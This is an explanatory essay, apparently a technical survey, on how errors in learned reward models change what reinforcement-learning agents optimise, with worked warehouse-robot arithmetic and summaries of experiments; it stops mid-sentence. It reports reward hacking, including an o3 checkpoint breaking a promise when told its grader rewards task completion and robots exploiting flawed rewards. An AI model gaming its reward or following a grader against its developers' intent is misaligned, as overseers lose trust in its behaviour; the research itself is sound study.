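# Errors in learned reward models and how they change what an agent ranks highest

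## What a learned reward is and how it ranks states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many other tasks, nobody can write down a suitable formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often lead to behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the people who wrote the formula. Engineers therefore fit a function to evidence of what people want, most often their choices between two samples of behaviour, and train the agent on the function's output.

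The fitted function is a *learned reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, which would express what the designers want, and it will contain errors. Where an error falls can matter more than how big it is, because the agent seeks whatever scores highest. A slight error near the top of the ranking can change what the agent pursues, while a large one among the worst outcomes may change nothing. The essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives a reason to take this risk, which is that a system that imitates people stays close to what they already know how to do, while a system given a reward can find strategies that nobody has demonstrated.

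### A robot with four places to stop

Suppose a warehouse robot sets out from a loading dock with a crate. A *state* is the situation at one moment (where the robot and the crate are), an *action* is something the robot can do there, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, which may involve chance. Every run ends in one of four states: the crate is on the correct shelf, on the floor beside the shelf, still at the dock, or in front of a fire exit. The designers would score these states 10, 8, 3 and −20, respectively, if they could put their wishes into numbers. The robot must cross a steep ramp to reach any end state except the one at the dock, and being on the ramp carries a reward of −1 for wear on the motor.

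The *return* of a run adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the rewards on individual states add up to a total for each course of behaviour, and these totals rank the courses. Climbing the ramp and shelving the crate gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The floor gives 6.2 and the fire exit −19, while leaving the crate at the dock ends the run at once with 3.

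The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends on the policy π, and for rewards on states it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state (for an end state, value and reward are the same):

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The ramp has a reward of −1 and the dock has a reward of 3, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would never leave the dock. The ramp's value is 8 under a policy that continues to the shelf and −19 under one that continues to the fire exit.

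Policies come into order by their expected return. Compare a cautious policy, which always puts the crate on the floor beside the shelf, with a hasty one that shelves it nine times in ten and blocks the fire exit the tenth time. The cautious policy gets 6.2. For the hasty one it helps to use *visit counts*, which record how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. Writing them F, the expected return of a policy is

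$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The hasty policy's counts are 1 for the ramp, 0.81 for the shelf and 0.09 for the exit, so its return is −1 + 8.1 − 1.8 = 5.3. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a closely related quantity, the occupancy measure, and note that it is convenient because it does not depend on the reward and the return is linear in it.

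Linearity means that the size of each reward matters as well as its rank. If the reward for the fire exit rises from −20 to −5, the four end states keep their order, but the hasty policy now gets 6.65 and overtakes the cautious one. A learned reward that ranks every state correctly can therefore still rank the policies incorrectly.

### Fitting the reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. For each pair the contractor picked the better clip, declared a tie, or marked the two as impossible to compare (those pairs dropped out of the data). Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and updated its policy against the current learned reward, people compared clips of what it did, and a neural network refitted the reward to all the comparisons so far. The link between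 reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise choices. With $\hat r$ for the learned reward and σ¹, σ² for the clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

and training minimises the cross-entropy between prediction and answer,

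$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

where μ puts weight 1 on the preferred clip, or one half on each for a tie. Chess players will recognise the Elo system, in which a gap in points predicts how often one player beats another. If two clips differ only in that one ends with the crate on the shelf and the other with it on the floor, the summed rewards differ by 2 and the model predicts that 88% of raters choose the shelf. A rater who does so adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who chooses the floor adds 2.13.

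The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward changes no predictions when the clips are of equal length. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not treating its raw score as an absolute amount of goodness.

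The formula's predictions also barely change once the gap is wide, which matters for the hasty robot. Suppose the fitted reward for the fire exit is −5 when the true reward is −20. The dock's reward is 3, so the gap is 8 instead of 23. The model predicts that a rater will choose the blocked exit about once in 3,000 comparisons with a gap of 8, and practically never with a gap of 23. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and that much noise would hide the difference. Yet whether the reward is −5 or −20 determines whether haste ranks above caution. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it suggests that comparisons between single outcomes determine their order far better than the size of a large gap.

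For language models, the prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as the action, usually in a single step without discounting. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, apply the same formula to two answers to one prompt. The rater need not be a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model labels scenes from a simulated robot arm, in pairs or in longer lists. Whoever supplies the labels, engineers fit the reward function to predict comparisons and then use it to train an agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a function that predicts comparisons well may still produce a poor policy.

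Reward models are one kind of *evaluator*, a learned function that scores options for an agent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes several kinds by what they predict. An ordinary reward model scores a whole answer, an outcome reward model estimates the chance that the answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A value function predicts future reward, and its training targets usually shift as the policy changes. Cost models predict how badly a course of behaviour breaks a rule, and judges are language models that assess the output of other models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes judges that write a critique, whereas other evaluators return only a score. All of these evaluators will produce an assessment of any input, including inputs quite unlike their training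 data.

### Three rankings

Suppose the robot's learned reward is correct for every state except the fire exit. No rater saw a clip that ended there, and the network, which takes camera images as input, assigns it a reward of 11 because the door frame looks like the shelf.

| Crate ends up | True reward | Learned reward | Return under true reward | Return under learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
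| On the shelf | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| On the floor beside it | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| At the dock | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| At the fire exit | −20 | 11 | −19 | 8.9 |

The designers rank the shelf highest, but the fire exit gets the highest learned reward. Only the learned ranking exists as a function that a computer can evaluate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, and models it as a random variable because the agent does not know it. The trained agent also has its own ranking, the order of outcomes it pursues in practice, which can differ from both.

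Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the states the agent met, so it gives no reason to favor one aim over another that earns the same reward in those states. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct throughout, so a reward error can't explain the result. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually went for the gem when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line (89% of 102 trials). Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute aim when it is easier to learn than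 the intended one or gives reward more often.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But this approach requires knowing which variation to add, and the experiments used small networks playing simple games.

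A large language model departed from its designers' ranking in a different way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint further on invented documents, some stating that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) rewards finishing the task, others that it rewards honesty. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% after the honesty documents. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. So by late in training, the model's behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and when the grader rewarded something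 the developers didn't want, the model tended to do what the grader rewarded. An agent can fail to pursue the reward it trained on, as in CoinRun, or it can follow its grader against the developers' intentions. A reward that ranks outcomes correctly is useful in either case, but the agent may still rank them incorrectly.

In agents that plan, rankings can differ from the reward for a further reason. Such an agent imagines a course of action, predicts the resulting state, scores that state with its value function, and carries out the plan with the best score. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about hypothetical brain-like AI, stresses that the reward function plays no part until the plan has run. Training makes the value function approximate the reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the score may be wrong. The warehouse robot would estimate the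 value of a crate at the fire exit without ever having put one there, and the reward function would correct that estimate only after the exit was blocked. In the essay's example, people avoid an addictive drug they have never tried, although the brain's reward system would score it highly. It is less clear how far the argument applies to today's language models, since their training mostly uses the value function as a baseline for updates rather than to choose among plans.

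### Harmless changes and harmful ones

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every return equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking if every episode has the same length, but the robot's runs differ in length. If we subtract 10 from every state's reward, stopping at the dock gives −7, while the ramp and shelf give −11 because the deduction applies twice in the longer run. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine this constant, so a reward that fits the raters' comparisons perfectly may still lead the robot to stop at the dock.

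*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lists every change to a reward that keeps the ranking of policies the same in a fixed environment. The changes are positive scaling, one kind of shaping (extra reward that guides learning), and shifting reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average. The paper also warns against judging how similar two rewards are by their numerical closeness. Multiplying any non-constant reward by a tiny positive number, and separately by the negative of that number, gives two rewards that are as close as one likes but rank all policies in opposite orders.

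A harmful change produces a *reversal*, a pair of outcomes that the true reward and the learned reward rank in opposite order. Two policies are reversed if one has the higher true return and the other has the higher learned return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if any such pair of policies exists. In its example, a robot cleans a house whose three rooms matter equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true scores are 1 and 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom still omits the third room, but it reverses no pair.

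The *margin* is the difference in true reward between the best outcome and the one that might displace it. In the warehouse, the shelf has a margin of 2 over the floor and 30 over the fire exit. *Regret* is the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. If an error ranks the floor above the shelf, the regret is 8 − 6.2 = 1.8. If it ranks the fire exit first, the regret is 8 − (−19) = 27. In this example, a small error can overcome the narrow margin, but the resulting regret is also small. Overcoming the wide margin takes an error of more than 30. An error that large is hard to make about a state that raters have compared with others, but easy to make about a state that none of them has seen.

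Such states are *unvisited*, or off-policy, meaning that the policy that produced the data seldom or never reaches them. The comparisons hardly constrain the learned reward in these states, and high accuracy on held-out clips from the same policy does not show that the reward is accurate there. Similarly, Skalse and Abate observe that an agent's policy can achieve the highest possible return while choosing badly in every state that it visits with probability zero.

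Optimising against a learned reward carries the agent towards such states, and the usual gauge of how far it has gone is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) between the trained policy π and the *initial policy* π₀, the policy before that optimisation began:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the trained policy and the initial one behave alike, and it grows as the trained policy does more of what the initial one rarely did. Suppose the robot's initial policy shelved the crate in half its runs and blocked the fire exit in one run in a hundred. Measured over end states, a policy that always shelves the crate has a divergence of log 2, about 0.7, and one that always blocks the exit has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. If the initial policy had never blocked the exit, the second divergence would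 be infinite. Engineers who train language models commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the learned reward, so that behaviour far from the initial policy needs a higher learned reward to be worth choosing.

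## How large an error must be to change the top-ranked outcome

For a single choice among fixed options, the answer is short. Suppose the learned reward R̂ is within ε of the true reward R for every option. At worst it underrates the best option, a, by ε and overrates a rival, b, by ε, which brings the two closer by 2ε:

$$\hat R(a) - \hat R(b) \;\ge\; R(a) - R(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

Errors of at most ε can shrink the margin R(a) − R(b) by at most 2ε, so a keeps first place if the margin is larger than that. In the warehouse example, the shelf has a margin of 2 over the floor, so it stays first as long as every error is smaller than 1. Any rival that overtakes a must have a true reward within 2ε of a's, so the regret can't exceed 2ε.

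Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so ε has no definite value until someone fixes that point. A learned reward that is 100 too high for every option has an error of 100 but still ranks the options perfectly, because the errors are equal. A rival overtakes the best option only when its error exceeds the best option's error by more than the margin between their true rewards.

### Errors that add up over time

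Reward errors add up over the states an agent visits. A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visit count, so the error in the return is the sum of each state's reward error multiplied by the same count. In a run that never ends, these counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If each learned reward is off by at most ε, the learned return Ĵ of any policy is therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of its true return J.

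Now let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the one with the highest learned return. The regret splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The outer brackets are at most ε/(1 − γ) each, and the middle one is zero or negative because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, so the sum is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 units of reward when γ = 0.99 and 20 when γ = 0.999.

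Whether a loss of 2 units is large depends on the task. If every step can earn up to 1, the highest possible return is 100 and the loss is at most 2% of it. But many tasks give a reward only once, at the end. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for completing a delivery, which takes ten steps and ends the run, and 0 at all other times. The true return from delivering is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Suppose also that the learned reward is 0.01 too high at the robot's starting point and correct everywhere else. Under the learned reward, standing still forever earns 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while delivering at once earns about 0.91. The robot therefore never moves, even though the error is only one hundredth of the delivery reward.

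Errors also accumulate in the predictions of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For these agents, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead they can count consequences and still avoid a relaxed form of reversal.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Both bounds need a limit on the largest error, but engineers can rarely check every state. They can measure the average error on held-out data, but a small average allows much worse outcomes. Suppose one state makes up 0.0001 of the data and the learned reward overrates it by 100. This adds only 0.01 to the mean error. If the true rewards all lie between 0 and 10, that state still ranks first under the learned reward by a wide margin.

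Suppose a state occurs with probability 0.0001 and the model overestimates its reward by 100. A held-out sample of 1,000 states will miss it about nine times in ten. When the sample does include it, squaring the errors makes the overestimate easier to see, because the state contributes 1 to the expected mean squared error (100² × 0.0001). A state that never appears in the data adds nothing to the mean error or the mean squared error, however much the model overestimates its reward.

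The average error also depends on how often the policy that produced the data visited each state, and training changes those frequencies. If the new policy visits some states C times as often as the old one did, its average error can be C times as large. Here C can reach 10,000, so an average error of 0.01 could become 100.

A learned reward can correlate strongly with the true reward and still rank the wrong outcome highest. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. True quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The learned reward weights true quality at 0.6 and an irrelevant feature at 0.4, and that feature is strongest in the third answer.

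| Answer | Share of outputs before training | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's outputs before training, the correlation between learned reward and true quality is about 0.88, but the third answer, which is the worst, has the highest learned reward. Its true quality is 0.5 below that of the first answer, which is the best. The learned reward is 0.28 too low for the first answer and 0.24 too high for the third. This combined error of 0.52 exceeds the 0.5 margin, so the third answer ranks above the first by 0.02, and the regret is the full 0.5. A model that always gives the third answer has an average quality of 0.4, compared with 0.743 before training.

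Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the learned reward and λ is the weight on the KL divergence. Gans shows that with a small enough λ, training leaves the model worse than it started. In the worked example, average quality rises to about 0.86 as λ falls to 0.035, then declines as the rare answer gains probability, and drops below its starting level at about λ = 0.008.

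### Choosing the highest score selects overestimates

Random errors across many options can mislead an agent even when no single score is biased. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally good options, and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero. The option with the largest positive error gets the highest score, and on average that error is about 3.2 standard deviations. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

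The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, n. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten options, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million. For very large n it approaches √(2 log n) standard deviations, but that formula is too high for n = 1,000, where it gives 3.7.

When all the options are equally good, the top-ranked one is worse than its estimate, but the regret is zero. Suppose instead that one option is better than a thousand others by 3 standard deviations of the error. That margin is comfortable against any single rival, but the highest-scoring of the thousand will outrank the better option about six times in ten. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so strictly no finite ε bounds them, and the ε that bounds them in practice grows with the number of options the agent considers. A reward model accurate enough to choose between two plans may therefore be too noisy to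 pick the best of a million.

The highest score tends to overstate the true reward. If we know how noisy the scores are, we can correct for this by pulling each score towards the average. When the errors all have the same spread, this makes the estimates more accurate but leaves their order unchanged. When the spreads differ, noisier scores are pulled further, so the order can change. Ranking by raw score therefore favours options that the reward model scores less reliably. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with a score of 3 and an error spread of 2 has an expected true reward of only 0.6, while one with a score of 2 and an error spread of 0.5 has an expected true reward of 1.6.

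### Keeping the best of n answers

Unequal spreads also matter in *best-of-n selection*, where a language model generates n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Selection succeeds if some correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

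Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers are Gaussian with μw and σw. Choosing the higher-scoring of two draws is more accurate than taking a single draw if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, which here means μc > μw. With very many draws, the top score comes from the extremes, so the top-ranked answer almost always belongs to the group with the larger standard deviation.

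| | Correct answers have the larger spread | Wrong answers have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

The dangerous case is the one at the top right, because a trial with few draws looks encouraging. The highest of n Gaussian scores lies roughly at μ + σ√(2 log n). Wrong answers start behind by μc − μw and catch up by (σw − σc)√(2 log n). Setting the two equal gives the crossover:

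$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

A mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3 give an n* of about 260. The exponential makes n* very sensitive to the spread gap. With the same mean gap, n* falls to 23 if the spread gap is 0.4 and rises to about 270,000 if it is 0.2.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, not the exact number of draws that maximises accuracy. The two agreed well in their tests on synthetic Gaussian scores, but they can differ widely. With score spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, a mean gap of 1, and a model that answers correctly half the time, numerical integration puts the peak accuracy, about 71%, at around 15 draws. At n*, which is about 260 draws, accuracy has fallen to about 64%. Selection does worse than picking an answer at random only after some 3,000 draws. I would treat the formula as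 a warning about which case applies, and only as a rough guide to the number of draws.

Even in favourable cases, the chance of selecting a wrong answer falls more slowly with an imperfect reward model than with a perfect checker. If a fraction p of answers is correct, a perfect checker choosing among n answers fails with probability roughly exp(−np). With Gaussian scores from a reward model, the probability of failure shrinks only as a power of n, up to slowly varying factors.

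Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In summary statistics for three combinations of test set and language model, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems fell into the dangerous case, where correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread.

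The Gaussian assumption fits less well. On one of the three combinations, normal distributions passed a standard goodness-of-fit test less than half the time. For wrong answers scored by one of the models, they passed 9% of the time. Skewed distributions usually fit better. The formula for n* depends on the Gaussian shape, though the general argument about extremes doesn't. The comparison of n* with the best number of draws used only synthetic scores. Errors with heavier tails than the Gaussian produce even larger overestimates, which may persist even with a KL penalty.

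With the smallest reward model, a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy over all problems still rose from 32.6% at 32 draws to 37.3% at 8,192, although it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where the paper reports reward hacking. Many problems in the dangerous case showed no visible harm, probably in part because their crossovers lie at very large numbers of draws. Putting the reported averages for one mathematics test into the formula gives an n* of about 4 for one reward model and over a million for another. These figures are rough because they mix problems of very different difficulty, but they suggest that knowing a problem's regime is of little use without also knowing how many draws it takes to reach the crossover.

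### When two rewards never disagree

Skalse and colleagues study a stricter condition than an unchanged top-ranked outcome. They ask when two rewards have no reversals at all, meaning that no improvement in the learned return ever lowers the true return.

Their main theorem covers all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions by chance, in environments with finitely many states and actions. If a learned reward ranks these policies even slightly differently from the true reward, it reverses the order of at least one pair, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

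The warehouse example shows why chance matters so much. Under the true reward, the shelf returns 8, the floor 6.2 and the dock 3. Suppose a learned reward lowers the floor's return to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the three outcomes keep their order. Now consider a policy that tosses a coin at the dock and either shelves the crate or stays put. Its return is 5.5 under both rewards, which is below the floor's true return but above its learned one. Any chance of shelving between 40% and 64% produces the same reversal, and a smaller error on the floor would narrow that range but not eliminate it.

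The general proof represents each policy by its visit counts. When every stochastic policy is available, these counts fill a solid region, so a policy in the interior can be changed slightly in any direction. Each reward has a direction in which return increases fastest. If the two directions are the same, the rewards rank all policies alike. If they differ, some small step raises return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

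A reversal can be harmless. In the coin-toss example, the shelf is still the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that fully optimises the learned reward loses nothing. Even an agent that stopped at the coin toss would lose only 0.7 compared with the floor. By the earlier bound, if every learned reward is within ε of the true reward, reversing any pair lowers the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). So the theorem and the bound are compatible, since small errors nearly always create reversals but those reversals lower the true return only slightly. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold.

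#### Restricting the policies

The theorem still holds after bad policies are ruled out, as long as the remaining set contains an open region, however small, in which every action probability can vary freely. The set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best meets this condition. So does the set of almost deterministic policies, such as those that take one action 99% of the time in each state and explore otherwise.

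If the agent can choose only among finitely many policies, however, such as the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that for every true reward there is another reward that is not constant and ranks the policies differently, yet never reverses the order of any pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward until a pair of policies switches order. The pair must tie just before it switches, and a reward with that tie has the required properties. The possible ties may be limited. In their example with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and a tie among any three forces a tie among all four.

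*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this second theorem, pointing out that it fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can avoid reversing the original ranking only by copying it or by giving both policies the same return. The paper also extends the main theorem to errors in a learned model of the environment, where reversals are again essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies. For finite sets, it finds that the conditions that guarantee a safe reward do not guarantee a safe model.

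The result for finite sets shows that some safe reward exists, but not that a reward fitted to human comparisons will be safe. A narrower guarantee can be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers two policies, the one that maximises its learned reward and a reference policy, and proves that the true and learned rewards do not rank them in opposite orders.

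Skalse and colleagues only partly resolve the case of infinite policy sets that contain no open region. Suppose policy A is truly better than B and B is better than C, while the learned reward ties B with C and puts A above both. If the agent may use only A or any mixture of B and C, no reversal occurs, because the learned reward ties all the mixtures. If it may also mix A with C, a reversal occurs because a mixture that is nearly all C gets a higher learned return than B but a lower true one. Whether restricting the policy set prevents reversals therefore depends on which mixtures it still permits, and the paper gives no general rule.

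#### Whether training finds a reversal

The theorem does not account for the path that training takes. A reversal involves two policies, and the agent may never come near either. Many reversals also involve policies with a low learned return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. If the learned reward for dishwashing ignores the climate, this policy creates a reversal, but training is very unlikely to reach it.

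Simple policies of this type are more worrying. An agent may come across one early in training, when the true return is still rising, and the agent's good behaviour may lead the engineers to trust the learned reward. Further optimisation then raises the learned return while the true return falls. The paper suggests weighting reversals by the probability that they occur in training, to separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. This requires assumptions about the training process that were deliberately left out of the theorem.

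Experiments support the distinction between a possible reversal and an actual one. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and co-workers, who wrote faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and found that training agents on them led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and so "cannot be safely optimized", but a proof that reversals exist can't support so strong a conclusion. Their practical advice, to use the learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate that policy before deploying it, is easier to accept.

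## Testing the ranking before training

Engineers usually test a learned reward before training a policy on it, because training a policy and then inspecting it is a slow way to find faults in the reward. The standard test uses comparisons that were not used to fit the reward. The reward's *accuracy* is the percentage of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the option the rater preferred.

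### Accurate rewards, poor policies

A reward can pass this test and still produce a disastrous policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted rewards for three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which a program used to correctly label 52,326 pairs of runs. The experimenters trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both agents under both rewards. Each cell below lists the agent trained on the learned reward first.

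| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward put the two agents in the wrong order every time. The agents found behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, so weak training can't explain the failures.

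The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, joint speeds were slightly higher when reward was high, and the network had learned a small positive weight on speed. The agent then reached speeds far outside the data, where that small weight produced a large score. The same reward correctly ranked an arm that only folded below an arm that reached the target. In Feeding, almost every run approached the mouth from the front, so the network could fit the data with the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. An agent can keep lowering the signed difference by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

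Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speed. This helped Reacher a great deal but not Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also uses. Hiding a relevant input severely hurt performance. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the Feeding agent trained on it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when they included it. An agent with the same restricted inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

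Noise in the labels was harder to notice. Reward models trained with either of two kinds of simulated rater noise had test accuracy at least as high as models trained on perfect labels, but they led to far worse policies. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

A larger set of held-out pairs from the same source would still contain no spinning arms. Even knowing the true reward doesn't remove the problem, because measuring its distance from the learned reward requires choosing the states to compare them on. When Tien and colleagues measured this distance, rewards fitted to noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean labels on the states in the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited.

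### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In those tasks, anyone who looked at the success rate would have noticed the failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that stays hidden even when the success rate rises. They studied Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two vision-language models that serve as rewards for robots. Both take the instruction and camera frames of an attempt. Robometer returns its estimated probability of success at the last frame, and RoboReward-8B returns a rating from 1 to 5, which the experimenters rescaled to between 0 and 1.

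The main task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*. These labels come from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which is not given to the reward models. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Copies of this policy were then trained on different rewards. The control reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer opened.

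| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The first and last rows are averages of five training runs each, and the other rows are averages of three. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more under Robometer than under the simulator measurement, with a 95% interval of ±3.8. Three more runs with each reward brought the difference to 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The task, initial policy and training algorithm were the same, which leaves the reward as the cause. Robometer's published recipe adds a score for progress at each step and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In related drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-object failures reached that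 threshold, but only 73% of successes did.

The effect was smaller when training started from a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. Over five training runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on the simulator measurement in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator measurement. The interval on the difference in wrong-object failures is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero.

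### How a good accuracy score hid the fault

The *AUROC* is the usual measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

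Every pair of a success and a failure contains either a wrong-object failure or some other failure, so the overall figure is exactly a weighted average:

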